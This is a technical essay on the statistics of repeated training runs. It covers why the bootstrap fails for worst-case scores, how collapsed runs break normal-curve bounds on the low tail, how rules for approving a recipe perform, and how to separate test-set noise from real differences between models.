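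Statisticians call a method *consistent* if its answer approaches the truth as the amount of data grows. In *Some asymptotic theory for the bootstrap*, Bickel and Freedman (1981) proved that the bootstrap is consistent in many situations, including for t-statistics and quantiles, and gave examples where it is not. In *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997) worked through a variation on one of those examples, the minimum.

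Let a be the lowest score that a recipe can produce, and suppose that the density of scores at a is some positive number f. The share of runs within t/n of a is then about ft/n. The chance that the worst of n runs lies farther than t/n above a is the chance that all n runs avoid this small region:

(1 − ft/n)ⁿ → e^(−ft)

The bootstrap calculation puts the observed worst run in place of a. The region of width t/n above it contains that run itself and N others. A resample avoids them all with probability

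(1 − (1 + N)/n)ⁿ → e^(−(1 + N))

N averages about ft, but it remains a random whole number however many runs there are. The bootstrap estimate is therefore always close to 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 or a later value in that sequence, depending on how many runs lie near the worst one, and it never converges to e^(−ft). The mean doesn't have this problem, because no single run has much influence on it in a large sample.

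### Repairs and what they assume

Novak (2009) proved in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of sample maximum estimation* that no method can consistently estimate the distribution of a sample's maximum in general. Reversing the sign of the scores turns the maximum into the minimum, so the result also applies to the worst run. Any fix to the bootstrap must therefore assume something about the tail.

The *m-out-of-n bootstrap* draws only m of the n scores each time. If m is a small fraction of n, most resamples leave out the worst run, so the minimum varies more from one resample to the next. Bickel and colleagues show that this restores consistency for the minimum if m grows with n but m/n shrinks toward zero.

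Resampling works well for predicting what smaller studies would find. Agarwal and colleagues drew smaller sets from 100 runs of each algorithm on each game to see how much published results based on a few runs could vary. When we draw five runs from 100, the worst run appears in only 5% of the sets, so our estimate of the distribution of the worst of five is fairly reliable.

Drawing pairs from five scores lets us estimate the worst of two runs. To convert that to the worst of five, we need to know how quickly the gap between the worst run and the lowest possible score shrinks as the number of runs, n, grows, and the pairs can't show this. If the density is positive at the lowest possible score, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the typical gap for five runs is 0.40 times that for two. If the density falls linearly to zero there, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the factor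 is 0.63.

The *smoothed bootstrap* adds a small random number, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, to every score it resamples. Noise with an SD of s/√n exactly corrects the bootstrap's narrowness for the mean. In the example, this SD is 0.053, and the resampled minimum then falls below 0.15 about half the time, as it should.

How far the smoothed distribution extends below the worst run depends on the noise we add. With a noise SD of 0.053, its 5% quantile is 0.11. Doubling the noise lowers it to 0.04. We assume that scores vary smoothly and that the tail just beyond the worst run looks like the chosen noise, so smoothing cannot reveal rare collapses missing from the sample.

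The *parametric bootstrap* fits a curve to the scores and draws new runs from it. With a normal curve fitted to the five scores, the resampled minimum falls below 0.15 in 52% of cases. This method fully assumes that the scores follow the curve's shape, so it has all the problems of the normal tolerance bound.

Simulating sets of five runs from the fitted normal curve gives a lower limit that is too high. Suppose we compute the estimated 5% quantile, x̄ − 1.645s, for each simulated set and take the value that 5% of the results fall below. In terms of the original runs' mean and SD, this limit is about x̄ − 2.8s, while the exact 95/95 bound is x̄ − 4.20s. Because the simulation treats the fitted mean and SD as the true ones, its limit has only about 80% confidence, even if the scores are normal. The exact factor is available, so there is no reason to use this simulation for a normal curve.

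### How many runs each target needs

The median is one of the few targets for which the simple percentile interval does reasonably well with five runs. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap distribution of a median looks nothing like the true sampling distribution, because it has only a few possible values, but that the interval is "not bad". With five runs, the interval extends from the worst score to the best. By a counting argument, it contains the true median 94% of the time for any continuous distribution. However, it is wide, and its coverage changes unevenly with the number of runs. With seven runs, it extends from the second-worst score to the second-best and contains the median only 88% of the time.

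The 5% quantile is harder to estimate. With up to 60 runs, the bootstrap 95% lower limit is the worst run. With five runs, that limit has a true confidence of only 23%. The confidence reaches 95% at 59 runs, but only by coincidence. With 61 runs, the limit moves up to the second-worst run and the confidence drops to 82%. Counting uses the same ranked scores and always gives the exact confidence, so there is no reason to bootstrap a low quantile.

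Bootstrapping a failure probability can be misleading. If none of five runs falls below the bar, no resample contains a failure either, so the bootstrap interval is from 0% to 0%, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 45%. When some runs do fail, the bootstrap upper limit is still too low. For three failures in 59 runs, it is 10.2% at 95% confidence, compared with a Clopper-Pearson limit of 12.6%.

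Rare collapses make the bootstrap interval for the SD unreliable, as they do the chi-square interval. If 5% of runs collapse, a 95% bootstrap interval can't be trusted with fewer than 59 runs, because more than 5% of sets that small will contain no collapse.

| Target | Runs needed for the ordinary bootstrap | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many tasks | 5 to 10 per task | |
| Mean on one task | 20 to 30, and more if the scores are skewed | t interval, for fewer runs |
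| Median on one task | 5 for a rough interval | Counting, for exact confidence |
| SD, if 5% of runs may collapse | At least 59 | None without outside knowledge of the collapses |
| 5%-quantile | No reliable number | Counting, from 59 runs |
| Failure probability | No reliable number if failures are few or absent | Clopper-Pearson limit, for any number of runs |
| Worst score of a new set of the same size | None | A repaired bootstrap, with an assumption about the tail |

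## Whether the scores of repeated runs follow a normal curve

Five runs are enough for a valid bound on the tail if a recipe's scores follow a normal curve. But if its failures form a separate group, five runs may miss that group, and the bound can be badly wrong. So how much we can trust a few runs depends on which kind of recipe is common.

### Tens of thousands of smooth scores on ordinary photos

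The largest experiments favor the normal curve. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. If 60,000 scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst should lie about 8.5 standard deviations apart, and rarely more than 9.5.

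| Epochs | SD (points of accuracy) | Best minus worst | Best minus worst, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 9.3 |

After only four epochs, the highest and lowest scores are much farther apart than they would be under a normal curve. After 64 epochs, which is full training for this network, they are about where they would be under a normal curve. None of the 60,000 fully trained networks collapsed, so at 95% confidence, at most 0.005% of such runs collapse.

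Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, looked for "black swans", meaning seeds with radically different results. Over 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 90.02% with an SD of 0.23 points, and it ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard counts this 1.82-point gap as evidence of black swans, because computer-vision researchers would treat such a difference as a real improvement. But 10,000 draws from a normal curve with the same SD would span about 1.77 points, so extremes like these are expected from that many runs. The histogram had a single peak, which Picard thought looked somewhat sharper than a normal curve's.

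Both experiments used ordinary test photos, and Jordan found that on such photos, after full training, whether a network gets one wrong hardly affects its chance of getting another wrong. A score is then the sum of thousands of nearly independent results, and such sums follow a normal curve closely. The smooth shape comes mostly from this test-set noise, so it is weak evidence that the models' own quality varies normally.

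Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, another image classifier, on ImageNet and scored them on three sets of shifted images. The largest SD, after correcting for test-set noise, was 0.26 points, on a set of sketches. Jordan assumes the scores are roughly normal and does not test this. Still, with an SD this small, large collapses would have to be very rare. If 1% of runs formed a separate group, that group could lie at most 2.6 points below the rest, because a larger gap alone would push the SD above 0.26. For this recipe, a few runs do provide some useful information about the tail, even on shifted data.

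### Trials that fall into groups

The scores of some other networks don't follow a normal curve. In *On the Distribution of Performance from Multiple Neural Network Trials*, Lawrence, Back and colleagues (1997) trained small networks 100 to 200 times per task and compared the results with a normal curve. When the task was to tell nasal vowels from oral ones, the median error was 18.4% and the mean was 19.2%, because most runs did well and a minority did much worse. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and a normal one, gave a p-value of about 0.0001.

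The same researchers show how the mean and SD can mislead. They trained five kinds of network to predict a chaotic time series, and the test errors of only one kind were compatible with a normal curve. Two of the others had almost the same mean error, 0.074 and 0.073, with SDs of 0.098 and 0.053. Their median errors were 0.008 and 0.069, so a typical run of the first network was more than eight times as accurate. A reader who assumed normal curves would still prefer the second, because its smaller SD makes it seem more consistent. The first network's mean minus one SD is also below zero, and no run can have a negative error.

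These networks were tiny, but the problem has also appeared with later methods. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained LeNet-5, an early image classifier, 16 times with the same settings. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of the 16 runs scored below 20%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of such failures is wide, from 7% to 52%. Even so, a normal curve does not fit the scores when most runs work and some learn almost nothing.

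Splits like this also occur on shifted data. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models, which had learned from captioned images, to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. They trained on one type of object, such as random squiggles, and tested on three others. They ran each recipe with five seeds, which changed only how the training examples were grouped into batches.

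Two of these recipes generalized better than the rest, and the runs of each split into a good group and a bad one. With a CLIP vision transformer trained on squiggles, four runs were nearly perfect on all three shifted test sets and one was much worse on all three. With a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters, three runs scored above 80% on every set and two did much worse. The same runs were low on every set, so an unlucky choice of test pictures probably doesn't explain the split. Five runs are far too few to estimate how common the bad group is. The 95% interval for its frequency is 0.5% to 72% with one failure in five runs and 5% to 85% with two. The paper's main results are medians over the five seeds, so one or two failed runs can't pull them down to the level of the failures.

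### Two regions of the loss surface

Scores alone may not show whether a few bad runs form a separate group or are the end of a long tail. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) instead looked at the weights of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned.

Their method starts with the weights of two models, A and B, and mixes them in varying proportions. A mixture αA + (1 − α)B is itself a set of weights, so one can load it into the network and measure its loss L, here on ordinary test data. The *barrier* between the two models is

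max over α of [L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B))]

If the barrier is near zero, the mixtures work about as well as the two models, and both models lie in the same low region, or *basin*, of the loss surface. If the barrier is high, the mixtures are much worse. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into groups.

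The models fell into two basins. Those in the larger one tended to take sentence structure into account, while those in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they did badly on the HANS cases where the lexical-overlap shortcut fails. The researchers found similar clusters in a paraphrase task, where further training fixed the models well inside the worse basin more firmly there.

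This is good evidence that the random draw can determine which rule a model learns, not just how well it learns it, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the scores. Basin membership explained only part of the long tail in HANS scores, and models near the boundary between the basins behaved a little like those on the other side. Two groups of models also need not produce two peaks in the scores, because an equal mix of two normal curves with the same SD has two peaks only if their means are more than two SDs apart.

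Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) confirmed the difference in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* by joining the early layers of one BERT model to the later layers of another. When the join came early, the combined model lost almost no accuracy. When it came in the last quarter of the layers, the combined model lost a lot of accuracy if only one of the two models generalized, but almost none if both were of the same kind. The test needed only ordinary data. However, the researchers compared the ten best models with the ten worst, so their result does not show that the 80 in between divide as clearly.

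### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies train enough copies of a language model to show the shape of the distribution. In the most informative one, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of seeds for each network size.

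The smallest networks all failed on the longer sums. From a certain size on, the runs split abruptly into successful and failed groups, and the successful share grew with network size. Anyone who trained only one network at each size might see a sudden jump in ability, even though the chance of success rose gradually.

To study larger models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then trained it further on different mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, using 80 seeds for each mix.

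| Share of exam questions in the training data | What the 80 runs did |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0%, because they did not answer in the required format |
| 10% | One group stayed near 0%, and another scored 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All scored around 25% or more |

The researchers still found two groups when they measured the loss, which changes smoothly. They checked this because scoring answers as right or wrong can turn a small difference between models into a large one, which could have produced the two groups. They confirmed the result with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest one with a single peak (p < 0.001). Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times larger, had no failing group with the 10% mix.

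These runs show that a modest change in the data can change the distribution of scores from one peak to two and back, so a normal-looking histogram from one recipe is weak evidence that a similar recipe will also produce one. They do not show how often a fully trained model collapses, because they shared most of their starting weights and the failing group failed at something as basic as the answer format.

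Larger models may be more consistent in general. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models drifted apart and then became more alike again late in training, but smaller models never became more alike again. This result is an average over many words, though, and models that agree on most words can still differ on a shifted test.

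Other recent work reports variation over three seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on grammar under 3,264 conditions and converted each accuracy to a learning score between 0 and 1. The gap in this score between the best and worst seeds had a median of 0.020, a mean of 0.061 and a 90th percentile of 0.160. The mean is three times the median, so the seed mattered much more in a minority of conditions than in the rest. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models after fine-tuning and found that, for some biases, certain seeds scored near zero and others much higher. Three seeds can reveal such differences, but they are too few to show whether the scores form two groups or one wide one. If one run in five fails, three runs will include no failure 51% of the time.

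### Six rules for approving a recipe

Choi and colleagues tested what happens when people judge a recipe by common summaries of its runs. They fine-tuned nine language models, from BERT-base to Qwen3-14B, to detect hallucinated answers. Each model had four recipes, with 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, for 36 in all. They ran each recipe 59 times, and the 2,124 runs took about 30 GPU-hours. The seed determined which examples a run drew from a larger pool, the order of those examples, and the initial weights of any new layers. The 500 test examples came from the same source as the training data, so the scores measure ordinary performance, not robustness to a shift.

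A run failed if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70, and a recipe was acceptable if at most 10% of its runs failed. The RoBERTa-large recipe described earlier, with a mean of 0.884 and 12 failures in 59 runs, is one of the 36. If all 47 passing runs had scored exactly 0.97, the 12 failures would have averaged about 0.55 and the SD would have been about 0.17. A normal curve with this mean and SD would put a quarter of all runs above 1, but balanced accuracy cannot exceed 1.

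Choi and colleagues then applied six approval rules to the first five runs of each recipe and to all 59. To check each rule on runs it had not used, they also split each recipe's 59 runs at random into 29 for the decision and 30 for the check, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The last column gives the share of approvals after which more than 10% of the 30 held-out runs failed.

| Approve the recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Of these, recipes with over 10% failures in the 59 runs | Approvals that the held-out runs contradict |
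|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| The median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| The bootstrap lower limit for the mean is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| The mean minus two SDs is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| At most 10% of the runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| The exact upper limit for the failure probability is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

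The first three rules do badly, but that alone is little evidence for or against a normal curve. Even if scores were perfectly normal, nearly half the runs would fail when the mean lay just above the bar. Some of the 15 wrongly approved recipes had means just above the bar, while others had high means but occasionally collapsed. More runs do not help, since they only make the estimate of the center more precise.

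The rule that subtracts two SDs is the best test of the normal assumption because it is meant to estimate the low tail. It did well with 29 runs per decision, when only 4.3% of its approvals were wrong. With five runs it approved 16 recipes instead of 11, although a careful rule should become stricter when there is less evidence.

Most of this happens because a small sample of runs may include no failures. Consider a recipe that scores 0.97 in 80% of runs and 0.55 in the other 20%. If one of five runs fails, the mean is 0.89 and the SD is 0.19, so the mean minus two SDs is 0.51 and the rule rejects the recipe. If none fails, which happens 33% of the time, the SD is zero and the recipe passes with a score of 0.97. The chance that it passes drops to 11% with ten runs, 7% with 20 and 0.5% with 59.

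The two-SD rule would be much less lenient if a recipe's scores followed a normal curve. If one run in five fell below the bar, five runs would pass the rule only about 10% of the time, because ordinary runs would vary enough to show that the bar is close. When failures form a separate group, the good runs lie close together and far above the bar, so they make the recipe look safe.

Simply counting failures has the same weakness with few runs. After five runs, 19 of the 36 recipes had no failures, but only 12 turned out to fail in at most 10% of their 59 runs. At least seven of the 19 had therefore just been lucky. The exact limit avoids this because it is still 37% after five runs without a failure. However, only nine of the 12 recipes passed under this limit. The other three, all based on DeBERTa-v3-base, had three to five failures each, which was too many to pass with only 59 runs.

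The held-out percentages are rough. A recipe with an acceptable true failure rate of 8% would still exceed 10% in about 22% of held-out sets of 30. All 36 recipes share one task, so the percentages would differ on other tasks. The approvals after five runs are based on a single set of five for each recipe. But the two-SD rule is too lenient for an arithmetic reason that applies to any recipe with a separate group of failures.

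### What would settle the matter for one recipe

When the other runs score close together, a single collapsed run is strong evidence that the scores don't follow a normal curve. No number of runs without a collapse can prove that the curve is normal, but such runs do limit how common collapses can be.

The first step is to look at every score. Lawrence and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution and, if some runs clearly failed, reporting what share they were. With only five runs, one can list the scores instead. A plot can also reveal a long lower tail when the low scores do not form a separate group. None of the 59 BERT-base runs described earlier failed, but the worst score was 0.17 below the median and the best only 0.02 above it, because accuracy cannot rise much above 0.97 but can fall far below it.

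Statistical tests can miss departures from a normal curve, so a test that finds none is no reason to assume a normal tail. In one experiment by Lawrence and colleagues, the histogram of 100 runs had three peaks, but the test for normality gave p = 0.088, which most researchers would not count as a rejection. The dip test, which checks for more than one peak, worked well for Zhao and colleagues because they had 80 runs and two sizable groups. A failing group with 5% of the runs can move the distribution at most 0.05 away from a single-peaked one, which is hard to distinguish from chance with a few dozen runs.

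Comparing the models' weights or internal features can help decide whether a doubtful run belongs to a known failing group. This comparison needs examples of both failing and non-failing runs, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that no run has yet shown.

Results from similar recipes are also of limited use. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with two recipes on the same 100-example task. With the first, 21% of runs failed. The second trained longer with a lower learning rate, among other changes, and 2% of its runs failed. The changes probably made failure less likely, but runs of the first recipe could not have shown by how much.

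Assuming a normal curve therefore saves runs in bounding the 5%-quantile only when the evidence for the curve comes from elsewhere, such as a large earlier set of runs of exactly the same recipe. Ruling out a failing group that makes up more than 5% of runs takes 59 clean runs, and the worst score of those 59 is already a 95/95 bound, whatever the shape of the distribution. Without outside evidence, a bound computed from five runs depends on an assumption that five runs are too few to test.

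## How much of the measured spread comes from the test set

A run can score below the others because its model is worse, or because the test set happens to include many examples that this one model gets wrong. In the second case, the model would catch up on a larger test set from the same source. *Test-set noise* is the part of the spread that would disappear with an unlimited test set. Counting failures and ranking runs both treat every low score as a bad run, whatever the cause.

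### Lucky seeds on ordinary photos

Jordan makes the best case that networks can score differently on a test set without one being better than another. The fully trained CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, but the best of the 60,000 seeds passed 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average. To find out whether such seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test photos into halves and scored every network on both. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, and the single best network did not beat it at all.

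Errors on individual photos were also nearly independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photo correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. The expected and actual figures differed by more than two percentage points for only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test photos.

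The observed SD was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 points that fully independent errors would give. Jordan estimates that the SD would be only 0.033 points on unlimited photos, so about 95% of the measured variance is noise from the finite test set. Retraining many times and keeping the best network would therefore gain almost nothing on new photos.

This result is about averages. After 128 epochs, two networks trained with different seeds still gave different answers on about 5% of the photos, though they made about the same number of mistakes.

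### Subtracting the noise

For each run, let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets test example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The score S is the average of all m of these values, and its variance over runs is

Var(S) = (1/m²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (1/m²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The sum of variances has one term for each of the m examples, and the sum of covariances has one term for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different examples. A covariance is positive when runs that get one example right are more likely to get the other right. If errors on different examples are independent, every covariance is zero.

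As the test set grows, the variance term shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but the covariance term does not. On an unlimited test set, the variance of the scores is therefore the average covariance between two randomly chosen examples. Call it V. The pairs in the actual test set are a sample of all possible pairs, so their average covariance is an unbiased estimate of V:

V ≈ m/(m − 1) · [Var(S) − (1/m²) Σ Var(Cᵢ)]

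In words, the formula adds up the variances of the individual examples, divides the sum by m², subtracts the result from the variance of the scores, and multiplies the difference by m/(m − 1). The last factor hardly matters for a large test set.

An invented case with five runs and four test examples shows the arithmetic.

| Run | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
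| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With n − 1 as the divisor for every variance, the scores have a variance of 0.081, or an SD of 0.29. The four examples have variances of 0, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.80. Dividing that by 4² gives 0.05. Subtracting this from 0.081 leaves 0.031, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.042. The corrected SD is the square root of 0.042, or 0.20.

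If each example kept the same number of correct answers but in different runs, so that three runs scored 0.50 and two scored 0.75, the scores would have a variance of only 0.019. The correction would still subtract 0.05, and the estimate of V would be −0.042. A true variance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of a small one must sometimes fall below zero.

The estimate is often negative when there are few runs. With five of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks instead of 60,000, it would have been negative about 56% of the time, assuming normal scores. When it was positive, it could easily have given an SD of 0.13 instead of 0.033. The error comes from the variance of the scores, which is hard to estimate from five runs. The sum of the individual examples' variances is quite precise, because their errors average out over thousands of photos.

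Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) split the variance the same way in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, three years before Jordan. Ten BERT runs on SNLI, an ordinary test set, had an SD of 0.11 points. Independent errors alone would produce 0.13, so their estimate of the remaining variance was negative too. Researchers often report a negative estimate as zero. This is sensible for one recipe, but setting negative estimates to zero before averaging many recipes' estimates would overstate the typical spread.

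The correction requires every run's result on every example. The mean accuracy a and the test set size m are still enough to bound the noise, because its variance is at most a(1 − a)/m. For the 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated photos, the noise has an SD of at most 0.0018. The measured SD was 0.024, so noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance in this case.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan gives a sharper formula that needs no repeated runs. The noise has a variance of about e/(2m), where e is the error rate and m is the number of test examples, provided the networks are *calibrated* as a group. For instance, of the photos that 30% of the runs label "cat", 30% must really show cats. The formula has a factor of one half because, if a share q of the runs choose a label and it is right with probability q, the chance of an error is 2q(1 − q) and the variance of one run's result is half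 of that. Over 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the spread almost perfectly.

Calibration can fail badly on shifted data. A calibrated recipe with two classes has an expected error rate of 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half, but the hundred BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues were wrong on 81% of the sentences with swapped subject and object.

### Why shifted data are different

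Jordan found that the argument for ordinary photos does not hold for shifted ones. The table gives the corrected SDs for the 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Corrected SD, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new set meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
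| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The corrected SD on the validation set is uncertain even with 1,000 runs. The measured SD was 0.118, and if the scores are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the corrected SD runs from zero to about 0.05. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap to ImageNet-Sketch.

Runs that did well on one kind of shifted image generally did no better on other kinds. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were weakly related, with an R² of 0.14, probably because both contain sketches. Every other pair of test sets had an R² below 0.01.

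Jordan connects the larger spread to a theory by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry. They analyzed logistic regression, a simple model, and found that its behavior depends more on the initial weights when the input is of a kind absent from the training data. This could explain why the runs differ on sketches but hardly differ on ImageNet-V2, although a result for logistic regression may not hold for deep networks.

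Unstable training can also produce real differences between runs on ordinary data. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Correcting for test-set noise reduced the SD from 0.80 points to 0.21 for BERT-base, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for BERT-large.

On language tasks, the share of the measured spread that comes from the test set depends heavily on how the test set was made. Zhou and colleagues compared the measured SD of ten BERT runs with the SD expected if errors were independent.

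| Test set | Measured SD, in points | SD if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SNLI-hard, a difficult part of SNLI | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| EQUATE, sentences from real sources | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| EQUATE, synthetic sentences | 3.47 | 0.31 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Stress test with numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 |

The three sets with a large excess consist of sentences built by rules, so many of their examples are nearly alike and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. One pair of HANS examples had a covariance of 0.278, the highest value that ten runs allow, so five of the models must have got both examples right and the other five both wrong.

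The correction treats these shared successes and failures as real differences between models, which is right for sentences built by the same rules. But such a test set represents only a narrow population of sentences. A model that fails on one template gets every sentence built from it wrong, and adding more sentences from that template won't average out the failure. The spread on HANS is therefore good evidence that the runs differ on similar sentences, but weaker evidence that they differ on unfamiliar sentences in general.

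### Permutations, split halves and more test clips

D'Amour and colleagues addressed the same question with a *permutation test*, which reassigns the errors at random among the models, recomputes the scores, and repeats this many times. If the real scores vary more than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. For the ResNet-50 copies, the p-value was 0.002 on ObjectNet but 0.203 on ordinary photos. For BiT, the values were 0.000 and 0.474. These results agree with Jordan's on both kinds of data, although the networks and method were different.

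The results for skin conditions are weaker. They come from shuffling the skin-type labels among the test images, which creates random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and checking whether the ten models' accuracies varied more on the real groups than on the random ones.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

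Only type IV stands out. Even if no group differed, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, which seems right.

For the eye-disease models, they estimated the standard error of each SD with the *jackknife*, which leaves out one observation at a time and measures how much the result changes. The SD for the new type of camera was 2.47 standard errors above the SD for the standard test set, which gives the p-value of 0.007. However, a standard error describes only the random error in an SD. The new camera's test set is smaller, so its noise could be about 3.6 times as large, and the test does not subtract this extra noise. Comparing two of the models gives better evidence. Their predicted disease rates were related to the actual rates in nearly the same way for the familiar cameras,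 but in clearly different ways for the new one.

Splitting the test set in half, as Jordan did, also gives a number that is easy to interpret. If r is the correlation between the runs' scores on the two halves, then r is the real share of the variance on one half. On the full set the noise is smaller, and the real share is

2r/(1 + r)

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao report a correlation of 3.1% for Jordan's experiment. For certified robustness, their own correlations between two halves of the test set, each with 50 images, were at least 96.6% for digits and as low as 31.1% for Mars frost. These correlations imply that differences between the networks, rather than the choice of test images, account for at least 98% of the variance for digits but only 47% in the frost setting with the lowest correlation. Removing the test set's contribution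 in that setting lowers the SD from 5.9 points to about 4.

These correlations are rough because each comes from ten networks. The 95% interval is about 86% to 99% for the 96.6% correlation and −40% to 79% for the 31.1% correlation. Le and Cao doubt that the choice of test images can explain such large variation in certified robustness or that more images would help. The digit results support their view, but a larger test set might well shrink the spread noticeably for several of the frost settings.

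The most direct test is to score the same models on more examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* did this with the six speech-recognition runs whose error rates spanned 0.04 points on familiar recordings and 8.57 on Common Voice. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice. The spread was also wider on Common Voice for a model four times as large, where three seeds spanned 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

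The researchers then enlarged a set of accented Common Voice clips from 2,333 to 8,998 and measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups. The SD of this ratio over the six seeds fell from 1.273 to 1.219. If the spread had been purely noise from the test set, nearly four times as many clips would have cut the SD at least in half. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of clips gives an SD of about 1.2, so nearly all of the spread is real.

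The larger set was also better balanced, since one accent group in the smaller set had only 51 clips. The noise must therefore have fallen by more than it would have from the added clips alone, which makes the small change in the SD more striking. The ratio closely follows each run's overall error rate on accented speech, so the result mainly shows that the runs differ in how well they handle accented speech in general.

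### What the noise does to the low tail

Adding noise to a set of scores spreads them out without moving their average, so the low tail reaches further down. Suppose the accuracies of a recipe's training runs, measured on unlimited data, would follow a normal curve with mean 0.80 and SD 0.02. Suppose also that testing on 300 examples adds noise with an SD of 0.02, and that the minimum acceptable accuracy is 0.76.

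| Test examples | SD of the noise | Measured 5%-quantile | Share of runs measured below 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.020 | 0.753 | 7.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.010 | 0.763 | 3.7% |
| 4,800 | 0.005 | 0.766 | 2.6% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.767 | 2.3% |

With 300 examples, the failure probability appears to be 7.9%, more than three times its true value. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Bounds from counting remain valid, but only for scores on this test set.

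The worst run's score understates its model's robustness the most, because that model is usually both weaker than the others and unlucky with the test examples. Here, the worst of 59 runs would average 0.735 on the 300 test examples. Half of the variance is noise, so the same model would average 0.767 on fresh examples.

Banks have a similar problem when they estimate the chance of a large loss. They simulate many market scenarios and then, within each one, run further simulations to value their holdings, which gives only a noisy figure for the loss. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, showed that this noise biases the tail probability by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of simulations per scenario. For a recipe's low tail, their result becomes

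added failure probability ≈ ½ · (variance of the noise) · f′(bar)

where f′(bar) is the slope of the density of the true scores at the bar. In the example, the formula adds 5.4 percentage points with 300 test examples, close to the actual 5.6, and a quarter as much with 1,200.

Test-set noise matters most when the bar lies on the steep side of a single peak in the density of scores, because a little noise then moves many ordinary runs across the bar. If failures form a separate group far below the bar, the density at the bar is almost flat and noise changes little. Noise with an SD of 0.02 can't turn a run that would score 0.97 into one that scores 0.55, so test-set noise doesn't explain collapses like those of RoBERTa-large.

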